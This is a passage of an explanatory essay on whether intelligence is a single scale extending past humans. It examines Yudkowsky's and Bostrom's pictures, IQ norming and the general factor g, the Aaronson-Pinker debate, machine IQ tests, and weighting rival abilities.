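# Is intelligence a single scale that runs beyond humans?

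## Three claims inside the idea of a scale of intelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence often place all minds, living or artificial, on a single scale. A mouse is near the bottom, humans are higher, and future machines are higher still. People who speak of "human-level" AI or superintelligence usually have some version of this scale in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, drew the best-known version of this scale in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that everyday experience suggests a scale with the "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. His own diagram places the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left of a line that continues to the right. The beings he put at the far end came from fiction and included brains the size of planets, "the better class of God", and Deep Thought, the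 computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels. Deep Thought started from "I think, therefore I am" and had deduced rice pudding and income tax before anyone connected its data banks. Yudkowsky admitted that he was generalising from fictional evidence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the picture from Yudkowsky, as Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book on the subject. *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a page from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reproduces the spoken version. In it, AI starts at zero, takes many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot, then passes the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compared progress in AI to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station".

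The dispute over this picture includes Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in 2017 on his site The Technium, and a 2022 exchange between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Aaronson posted as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Philosophers have since joined in, including Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), whose *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on an earlier critique by Susan Schneider.

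### The claims, and why they are separate

Critics and defenders need a common idea of what the scale is meant to measure. Pinker, in the exchange with Aaronson, proposed "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel use nearly the same words. Both the goal and the environment matter. In Pinker's basketball example, a strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a mind is more general the wider the range of goals and environments in which it succeeds. Even a very simple system succeeds in some of them, and no finite system could succeed in all.

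This definition leaves open whether anyone can add up success across different goals into one amount. It also leaves open how high success can go. The picture of the line answers both questions at once, and in Yudkowsky's version it answers a further one about what lies at the end. Three claims are in play:

- The ranking claim: a single quantity orders all minds, so that of any two minds either one has more intelligence or both have the same.
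- The extension claim: intelligence continues well past the human range, so that minds far more capable than any human are possible.
- The omniscience claim: enough intelligence would let a system know, or work out, every truth about the world, including the future.

Any one of these could be true while the other two are false, as three imaginary cases show.

The ranking claim would be true and the other two false if every mind had an exact score, the best humans already had the highest possible score, and even they could not predict a coin toss. Noughts and crosses is an example of a task with a highest possible score, because nobody can improve on perfect play.

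Of the three claims, only the extension claim would hold if someone built an Einstein and a Jane Austen who each thought a thousand times faster than the originals, but no common measure ranked one above the other and neither knew everything.

Of the three claims, only the omniscience claim would be true in a world where the truths were simple enough for patient humans to work out all of them, no machine could think better than humans, and animals had talents too different to rank.

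The last case is far-fetched, but it only has to be coherent. The second case comes from Aaronson, who meant it seriously. He supposed a computer that simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its natural speed. Given the physics of 1904, it would reach special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, and it would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. He also imagined sped-up copies of other scientists and artists, including Austen. Aaronson conceded that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence. He wanted one possible thing that almost everybody would call superintelligent, which required neither a scale nor omniscience. Pinker doubted that speed alone would count as superintelligence.

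Because the claims are separate, an argument for one may not support the others. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay defending the extension claim, argues that human ability is not a natural plateau, and that evolution left it where it is because of constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. These constraints are a decent reason to think that a better mind is possible, but no reason to think that any mind could deduce income tax from its own existence. Objections are just as limited. Kelly argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. That does not follow, because one mind could still be better than another in every dimension.

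### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

In mathematics, a total order is one in which every pair can be compared. Height gives a total order of the people in a room, if ties count as comparisons, because for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. In a partial order, only some pairs can be compared.

School marks show how a partial order arises. Suppose Ana has 9 in mathematics and 7 in French, Ben has 8 and 6, and Cara has 6 and 9. One candidate dominates another by being at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Ana dominates Ben because her marks are higher in both subjects. Neither Ana nor Cara dominates the other, because each is ahead in one subject.

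A teacher can still rank the students by giving each subject a weight. If mathematics counts for a share *w* of the total and French for 1 − *w*, Ana's total is 7 + 2*w* and Cara's is 9 − 3*w*, so Ana leads if *w* is above 0.4 and Cara leads if it is below. The marks don't show which weight is right. Ben's total is 6 + 2*w*, one point behind Ana's whatever the weight. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order of two students unless one dominates the other.

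The ranking claim is that minds form a total order, in which any two can be compared, and that this order doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. If the claim is false, minds may still form a partial order, in which many comparisons remain sound. Aaronson's fast Einstein ranks above the historical Einstein because he can do all the same things faster. But the fast Einstein and the fast Austen may be like Ana and Cara, with neither ranking above the other.

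The two most influential definitions of a mind beyond the human one fit this looser structure. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom defined superintelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from his 2014 book, as any mind that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

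Both definitions compare machines with humans activity by activity, not by a single total, and neither mentions knowing everything. Good's is stricter because his machine has to beat the finest mathematician at mathematics and the finest novelist at novels, which is more than dominating any one person. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows humans to stay ahead in a few activities, and "of interest" requires someone to decide which activities count. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense therefore need not dominate humans in the strict sense.

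Whether intelligence is a total or a partial order also affects whether AI must pass through human level on the way to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that anything that climbs smoothly up a single scale from below humans to above them must at some point equal them overall. On a partial order, a system could begin worse than humans at everything, become better at some things while staying worse at others, and end up better at everything, without ever being equal to a human. The route of Bostrom's train would then not include Humanville Station. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Schneider's warning that people who wait for an AI that behaves just like a human as the sign that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard.

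### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even if the ranking claim is true, a single order of minds would not justify saying that one mind is twice as intelligent as another, or that machine intelligence is growing exponentially. Whether such statements are justified depends on the kind of measurement scale, and three kinds matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much.

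An interval scale has equal steps. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the rise from 20 to 30. But the zero point is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, even if both are measured in feet or inches.

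| Statement | Ordinal (places in a race) | Interval (Celsius) | Ratio (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is more intelligent than B" | yes | yes | yes |
| "A is as far ahead of B as B is of C" | no | yes | yes |
| "A is twice as intelligent as B" | no | no | yes |
| "Intelligence grows exponentially" | no | no | yes |

The last row matters because forecasts of an intelligence explosion often rely on it. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If a machine scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years, its score appears to do this. But if the scores are only ordinal, any relabelling that keeps their order is equally legitimate. One could write the same results as 1, 2, 3, 4 and see steady growth, or as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and see slowing growth. An interval scale rules out relabellings that change the relative sizes of the steps, so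 on such a scale one could say that each year's gain was double the previous year's. To say that intelligence itself had doubled, one would also need to know what zero intelligence is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel correctly observe that without a linear ordering, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially, but a linear ordering alone is far from sufficient.

Yudkowsky's essay recounts a disagreement of this kind. Douglas Hofstadter, the author and cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The two men agreed about the order but disagreed about the distances, which a ranking could not have settled. Yudkowsky measured distance by the design of the brain, noting that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. In the comments on the original post, in a thread that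 opens *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, a reader pointed out that mice have all of these too, so by the same measure the mouse belongs right beside Einstein. A deeper problem is that distance in design need not match distance in ability, since a small change to a brain might make a great difference to what its owner can do. Bostrom's talk uses another measure, the years of research between one stop and the next. Years form a ratio scale, but here they measure the researchers' labour rather than intelligence.

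Test scores do not supply the missing unit either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The first person's score is 50 per cent higher, but it would be absurd to call that person 50 per cent better at mathematics. Mathematical ability, unlike the score, has no known true zero. The first person is probably the better mathematician, but the scores do not show by how much. Sprinting is an exception. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional, because the time directly measures the ability in question, which is speed.

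Speed of thought is like sprinting in this respect. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who thought ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a person's thinking by ten. A clock could confirm that Aaronson's Einstein is a thousand times as fast as the original, but calling him a thousand times as intelligent would require a unit of intelligence and a zero point.

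## What an IQ score measures, and whether it extends past the human range

Intelligence tests are the most developed attempt to measure intelligence with a number. An IQ score shows how a person ranks among people of the same age, so it depends on who else is in the ranking. People nevertheless often apply this scale to machines, for example when they imagine a superintelligence with an IQ of 1,000.

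### From a raw score to an IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet published the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. In 1912 William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age, as estimated by such a test, by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This formula does not work for adults, because a 40-year-old who performed like a typical 80-year-old would have an IQ of 200.

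Modern tests have kept the name "intelligence quotient" but no longer divide anything. The publisher of a test produces the scores by a procedure known as norming:

1. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, chosen to resemble the population, and sorts them by age.
2. For each age group, it works out what share of people fall below each raw score.
3. It finds the point on a bell curve (the normal distribution) that has the same share of people below it. It expresses this point as a number of standard deviations, *z*, above or below the average.
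4. It calculates the IQ as 100 + 15*z*.

Suppose a 30-year-old answers 42 of 60 questions correctly, and 84 per cent of people of that age score lower. On a bell curve, that is one standard deviation above the average, so this person's IQ is 115. If 98 per cent of 70-year-olds score below 42, a 70-year-old with that score would have an IQ of about 130.

The publisher chooses the bell shape. The raw scores can have any distribution, and step 3 stretches or squeezes them until they fit the curve. Norming preserves only the order of the scores, so as a measure of ability, IQ is an ordinal scale.

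Test publishers also set the average score to 100. Over the twentieth century, people in many countries answered more and more questions correctly, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so publishers recalibrated the average on new samples of people. A person who gives the same answers before and after such a revision can lose several IQ points. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning overnight, the average IQ after the next revision would still be 100.

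The bell curve also fixes how rare each score is.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.67 | about 1 in 76 billion |

Very high IQ scores rest on very little data. In a norming sample of 2,000 people, only two or three would be expected to reach 145, and probably nobody would reach 160. An IQ of 200 is so rare that fewer than one person alive would be expected to have it. Because IQ is based on rank, if all eight billion people alive took a perfect test, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195 regardless of what that person could do.

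An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. On the bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>784</sup> would score that high, while the number of atoms in the observable universe is usually estimated at about 10<sup>80</sup>. An IQ of 1,000 is therefore a rank in a population that could never exist. Because it is a rank and not an amount, it does not mean ten times the intelligence of an average person.

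The test also has a maximum score. Someone who answers all 60 questions correctly gets the same score as anyone or anything more capable. Harder questions would separate them, but norming those questions would again require people who differ in how well they answer them.

### The positive manifold and the general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904, partly from schoolchildren's marks in different subjects, and later researchers have found it in nearly every set of mental tests. Without this pattern, IQ would be of little interest, because a score would depend entirely on which questions the publisher chose.

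A correlation measures the strength of such a tendency. It is 1 when two scores rise and fall perfectly together, 0 when neither helps to predict the other, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and, for comparison, 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

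A correlation of this size allows many exceptions. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That is about the 99th percentile, which is high for someone selected only for chess, but many people who cannot play chess well score higher. We should expect this when a correlation is imperfect. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, people four standard deviations above average in one are on average only two above in the other.

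The general factor, or *g*, summarises many correlations in one variable. To see how researchers extract it, suppose a large group of people take four tests (vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and digit recall) and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The usual measure of how much people differ is variance. Researchers rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4.

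The next step is to look for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of this variance as possible, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Since the four tests are alike in their correlations, the best choice is to give each a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is

¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

The 4 inside the bracket is the number of tests, and the 12 is the number of ordered pairs of different tests. This sum, known as the first principal component, accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5 per cent of the total variance. The other three components account for 12.5 per cent each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each of the four components would account for 25 per cent.

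Spearman's method, factor analysis, divides the variance slightly differently. It treats each score as partly due to a shared factor and partly specific to the test. A test's correlation with the factor is its *g* loading. If every test has a *g* loading of about 0.71, then any two tests correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, as in the data. The factor then accounts for half the variance of each test and all of the correlations between them.

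This calculation would work for any set of positively correlated scores, including the scores of athletes or the ratings of cars, so the existence of *g* as a statistic shows little about what produces it. The calculation also uses only differences between people. If everyone could do some task equally well, scores on a test of it would have no variance and could not correlate with anything. An ability that all humans have equally and chimpanzees lack might therefore be the most important part of human thinking and still not affect *g*.

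### Rival explanations of *g*

Spearman's explanation was that all mental tasks draw on one general resource, which he compared to energy, and that people differ in how much of it they have. Later researchers have proposed more concrete common causes, such as the speed of nerve signals or the capacity of working memory.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the positive manifold does not require any common cause. In his sampling model, the mind has a great many small elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and that having more of one does not make a person more likely to have more of another. Each test draws on 500, chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about 250, because half of the elements in one test also fall in the other. A person's score on a test is the sum of that person's elements in it. Since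 half of what goes into each score also goes into the other, the correlation is

250 ÷ 500 = 0.5

This is the same correlation as in the example above, so the first component again accounts for 62.5 per cent of the variance. But this model has no general resource. The component is a rough total of independent elements, and it correlates at about 0.89 with the sum of all 1,000.

The two theories also give the same result when tests draw on shares of the elements other than one half. If one test draws on 81 per cent of the elements and another on 36 per cent, the model gives a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Spearman would expect the same correlation between two tests with *g* loadings of 0.9 and 0.6. A researcher could not tell from the correlations alone which theory was correct.

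Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meaning of new words. In a simplified version, each of four abilities has its own natural limit, and these limits are uncorrelated across people. If each ability ends up at its own limit plus 0.16 times the sum of the other three, the final abilities correlate with one another at almost exactly 0.5, and the same general factor appears.

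Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model, but its elements are not all equal. Each test uses some processes specific to its subject, such as handling words or shapes, and some general ones, such as keeping attention on the task and holding information in mind. Many different tests use the general processes, which is why scores correlate. The general processes can also act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of the steps in a pattern puzzle will fail it, however good they are at picturing shapes. On this theory, *g* is an index, like a cost-of-living index, and no single thing in the brain corresponds to it.

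The correlations do not show which of these explanations is right, so researchers have looked for other evidence, but a simple common cause has been hard to find in the brain. Alexander puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.2, so brain size accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in intelligence between people. He adds that about 70 per cent of the variation in adult IQ is genetic. This is consistent with a common cause, but also with the other theories, since genes could affect many separate elements.

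Studies that follow people over time give mutualism some direct support. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017 that adolescents and young adults with better vocabularies went on to gain more in reasoning, and that better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. But test scores already correlate in young children, which some critics consider too early for mutual help to be the full explanation. Process overlap theory predicts that correlations should be weaker among high scorers, because general processes limit their performance less often. Many studies find this, though the effect is usually small and doesn't appear in every dataset.

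Researchers agree that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, but they have not settled why. More than one theory could be true, because a brain could have some properties that help with every mental task, many elements that several tasks share, and abilities that strengthen one another during childhood.

### Whether the same test measures the same thing in a machine

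A test can measure an ability well in one group and badly in another. An English vocabulary test may reveal something about the reasoning of people who grew up speaking English, because they all had a similar chance to learn the words. Among recent immigrants who are still learning English, it mostly measures how much English they know.

Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it between two groups if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

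P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

where the bar means "given". To check this, researchers compare large samples from both groups. They look at whether the same tests go together in each, whether the loadings are equal, and whether people of equal ability get equal scores on average. Without invariance, a score of 120 in one group and a score of 120 in the other may have nothing in common except the number.

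The clearest case of IQ tests failing to measure intelligence in a machine dates from 2003, when David Dowe and Pritika Sanghi reported on a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some tests. The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, and it had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, then the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computer scientists to let their systems take a battery of IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would soon accept. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that a program had already taken IQ tests.

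The program did well because IQ tests reuse a few formats. One asks for the next number in a series such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19. The answer is 32, because each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2. A person who finds this has probably tried several ideas while holding them in mind, and people who can do that tend to be good at other things. The program checked the series against a short list of known types. For formats it did not cover, it received the score expected from random guessing. It could do nothing except answer such questions, so its score did not predict what the same score predicts in a person.

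One could build a test battery that people pass and current programs fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from software. The designers would have to replace the questions as machines improved. They would choose questions that are hard for machines, which has no particular connection with how well the questions measure intelligence.

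Norming is a deeper difficulty because, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo pointed out, machines have no population to sample. Engineers can build any number of copies or variants of a program, so the "average machine" depends on what they choose to build. Without a population, researchers cannot say how hard a question is for machines in general, and someone could write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones. Researchers also cannot calculate *g* loadings for machines, because a loading is a correlation across a population.

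Using the human loadings for machines does not help. If they applied, tests with high *g* loadings should be hard for machines and tests with low loadings should be easy. Arithmetic fits this pattern, but two other tests do not. Completing series has a high loading in humans, yet the small program was good at it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a low loading, yet most software still could not do it in 2012. Software can now read such letters, but the argument requires only that the order of difficulty differ between humans and machines.

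Unlike that program, language models were not written for IQ tests, and they can answer questions in many formats and on many subjects. Their IQ scores are still hard to interpret. In April 2025 the journalist Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI, reported that OpenAI's model o3 scored 136 on Mensa Norway's online test and 116 on a test that Lott kept off the internet. About 1 person in 120 scores 136 or higher, and about 1 in 7 scores 116 or higher. One likely reason for the gap is that models are trained on internet text, which may include the public test and discussions of its answers. IQ norms are meant for test-takers who have not seen the questions.

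Another problem is that a language model can score very high on some parts of a full IQ test and very low on others. In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave several models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Most of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory and the 98th for verbal comprehension. Models that could take images as input scored between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles on visual reasoning. The 98th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 131, and the 10th to about 81. A 50-point gap between parts of the test would be very unusual in a person and might lead a psychologist to look for a brain injury. Averaging the parts would give the models an unremarkable IQ that didn't match their ability in any of these areas.

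Newer models may have narrowed that gap, and a future one might get top marks on every part, but the meaning of the score would still be uncertain. Digit recall is a useful test of people because human working memory is small and many other tasks depend on it. A language model can look back at the whole list of digits in its input, so a perfect score shows little about how well it would do at anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that excellent performance on an IQ test cannot justify assuming that an AI has broad abilities beyond that kind of task.

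Language models may still have general ability, but human norms and human loadings are the wrong evidence for it. There may be a general factor in the scores of AI systems, but researchers would have to establish it from those scores, not from human ones.

### Pinker, Constantin and Legg on extrapolating *g*

The writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments about *g* may have primed people to see intelligence as something real, on a linear scale that includes all species and machines. Pinker defends *g* against critics who deny that it is real, but he rejects the concept of superintelligence.

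In his first exchange with Aaronson, Pinker called *g* a variable that sums up many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as cortical thickness and the speed of nerve signals. He compared it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but does not explain how a car moves. He gave the full argument in a second exchange in 2022, which Aaronson posted as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

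Pinker first argued that *g* measures differences among humans within the narrow range that humans occupy, and that it exists as a single variable only because test scores correlate. He likened it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also be better fencers and shooters on average, probably because they are healthier and fitter, but we learn nothing about how bodies work from that correlation, and it is no reason to expect a "superathlete" who is far better than any human at everything.

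He added that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. Such programs did not lead to driverless cars or cures for cancer. He thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

Aaronson passed on a reply from the writer Sarah Constantin, who started from what Pinker accepts. If *g* accounts for much of the difference in performance on nearly every intelligence test, and also correlates with physical features of the brain, she argued, it may be a sign of something that matters beyond those tests. It would then be reasonable to suppose that this something continues well past the highest level yet seen in a human, though not to "godlike infinity".

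Aaronson noted that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had discussed the same question at length in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Legg wanted an absolute measure of intelligence rather than an extended IQ scale. He thought that a score relative to a group was unsuitable for machines, since some might perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the group would change constantly as technology advanced. He expected intelligence beyond the human maximum for engineering reasons. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of that time used 10 megawatts, and signals in a wire travel about four million times faster than signals in a nerve.

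The two sides disagree less about *g* than it first appears. Constantin and Legg need only assume that something behind IQ scores can increase, even if scores above 200 mean nothing. Pinker can accept that machines will beat humans at one task after another, but he denies that a single quantity called intelligence will explain it.

In his comparison with Superman, anyone can imagine a being with flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and engineers have built machines with each of these, but no single physiology provides them all. Aaronson replied that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why one device should play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums. Computers can do all of these because each task consists of storing and processing symbols. The computer example shows that abilities which look unrelated can have a common source that nobody has yet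 identified, though it does not prove that intelligence is like computing.

### What would have to be true of *g*

For *g* to support predictions about minds beyond the human range, at least three things would have to hold:

- Something behind *g* must cause people to do better across many tasks, and must not merely summarise the fact that they do.
- More of it must continue to help at levels that no human has reached. A relationship that holds within the human range may flatten or reverse outside it, as it does with height and most sports.
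- Machines must have the same thing, or something that plays the same part in them.

The theories of *g* give different answers to the first two conditions.

| Theory | What *g* is | What may happen above the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The amount of a resource that all tasks use | All abilities rise together for as long as more of the resource helps |
| Sampling | A rough total of many separate elements | Abilities rise until a mind has every element |
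| Mutualism | A result of abilities helping one another to grow | Abilities rise together only if they help one another in the new mind too |
| Process overlap | An index of general processes that limit many tasks | Abilities rise until more specific processes become the limit |

Constantin's argument is strongest if *g* reflects a common cause. If people with high *g* simply had faster nerve signals, for example, a machine with faster signals might have more of whatever makes them clever. But we would then be extrapolating signal speed, and the role of *g* would have been to help us identify it.

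Even if *g* is only a total, as the sampling theory holds, the scale could extend far past the human range if there are many elements to count. Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each person has each of them with a chance of one half. The average person has 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. Someone with an IQ of 145 has about 547, and the top person among eight billion has about 600. A mind with all 1,000 would be almost 32 standard deviations above average. With only 20 elements, about one person in a million would already have them all, so the best humans would be at the ceiling. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. Even with 1,000 elements, the scale describes only better minds of the human kind. It ends at a mind that has all 1,000, and it leaves out any elements that no human has.

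The condition about machines is the hardest to meet. Human brains have roughly the same design and learn through similar childhoods, which is probably one reason a single number describes their differences so well. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to Alexander's essay, describes a hypothetical "football quotient" that would also give decent results for basketball players. It would work because both sports draw on running, balance and stamina, and players of both have human bodies. A forklift truck is far stronger than any footballer, but we couldn't use its strength to predict how well it would play football.

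Alexander thinks the condition can be met without an exact scale. He treats intelligence as a bundle of useful correlations, like strength. There may be no answer to whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, just as there may be no answer to which of two champions is stronger when they win at different events. But Einstein was smarter than a toddler, because he could do better at nearly every task. Alexander applies the same reasoning to other minds, since humans do better than chimpanzees or cows on both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 does better on both than GPT-2. Animals with more neurons tend to do better at many tasks, and AI models improve at many tasks when developers give them more computing power and data.

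This argument is better than extending the IQ scale because it relies on comparisons that one can check directly. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because those comparisons give only a partial order. Evidence on how abilities correlate across species and machines is missing, and the human figure of 0.72 cannot replace it, because evolution and engineering could have produced minds whose abilities went together in some other way.

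In 2022, Aaronson pointed to evidence from language models. They had first struggled with arithmetic, then mastered it, then mastered multi-step word problems, but could not yet do well in elite competitions. People learn mathematics in the same order. Aaronson asked Pinker how to explain this unless mathematical ability is a meaningful quantity and the models were gaining more of it. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the next stage, with gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

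The pattern Aaronson observed is real, but it has other possible explanations. Language models learn from human writing, which contains more easy problems than hard ones, and problems with more steps offer more chances for mistakes. Earlier machines did not follow the human order. Calculators did arithmetic perfectly but could not read a word problem. At most, Aaronson's observation supports a scale of mathematical ability for one family of machines trained on human writing, which is far narrower than a scale for all minds.

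Pinker is therefore right that IQ and *g* cannot by themselves place a machine above or below a person. But this does not show that the human maximum is a limit. The results of human sprinters give no basis for predicting the speed of a car, yet cars are faster. Legg's comparisons of power and signal speed are evidence about what machines might do, and that evidence does not depend on the correlation Spearman found.

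## The argument that abilities are too many to rank

IQ cannot place people and machines on one scale, but perhaps some better measure could. Several critics think that none could, because intelligence is a large collection of abilities and nothing settles how much each should count. Put together from their writings, the argument is:

1. Intelligence is success at reaching goals in environments by using information.
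2. There are a great many goals and environments.
3. Success with one goal or environment need not bring success with another.
4. No way of weighting goals and environments against each other is the correct one.
5. Therefore no single ranking of minds by intelligence is the correct one.

In a 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker defined intelligence in terms of using information, by which he meant performing computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. He argued that a system's goal has to be built in from outside and that no physical system can foresee everything in its world. He concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans can cope with only a small part of this range. Almost any human plan would quickly fail in the deep sea or the centre of a star, and our echolocation might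 seem poor by a dolphin's standards.

In a 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly argued that a mind is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, which vary separately between individuals and between species. If intelligence were a single dimension, he wrote, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and nobody has a measure for doing so. The computer scientist Davis had made the same point in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, where he wrote that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals, or even a definition of it.

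The premise about weights comes from Chilson and Schwitzgebel. They imagine researchers who divide thinking into types of task, give each type a weight, measure a system's performance and combine the results. One model built this way might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different number.

Having many different goals doesn't necessarily require many separate abilities. Someone who can find the way to the library can usually find the way to the bakery. Pinker's own definition suggests why. Logic and cause and effect hold in most environments, so a system that handled them well would have an advantage in many of them. Pinker argued the other side by pointing out that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about parts of quantum physics, and he thought that only a world government could save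 humanity from destroying itself. Such cases show that brilliance in one field doesn't guarantee good judgement in another, but brilliant physicists may still be better than average at other things. The argument therefore depends largely on how strongly abilities correlate.

### An example with three abilities

Suppose we score a human and two AI systems out of 10 on calculation, memory and planning.

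| | Calculation | Memory | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, planning counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| System Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

System Y dominates the human, so it stays ahead whatever the weights. System X beats the human on equal weights and loses when planning counts for half. If planning counts for a share *w* of the total, X's average is

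9(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 9 − 7*w*

however we divide the rest between calculation and memory. X is ahead of the human if *w* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If *w* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent, X is ahead of Y as well.

Even with equal weights, the average depends on how we divide up the abilities, so equal weighting isn't neutral. Suppose we replace the planning test with three tests, on planning a route, a budget and a dinner, and X scores 2 on each. With equal weights on all five tests, X's average falls to 4.8, although X hasn't changed. This is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the list of abilities as well as the weights.

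We don't have to add the scores, either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider formulas in which a serious weakness lowers the result, no matter how strong the other abilities are. One such formula multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. It gives X about 5.5 and the human 6, even though it treats all three abilities alike.

The argument shows that no exact set of weights is correct, but people who roughly agree on the weights can still agree about some comparisons that dominance leaves open. If everyone accepted that planning should count for no more than 40 per cent, X's weighted average would be at least 6.2, and X would be ahead of the human on every weighting within that limit.

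### How much correlation a useful ranking needs

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale would lose a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. By the same reasoning, it would lose much less if the correlations were strong.

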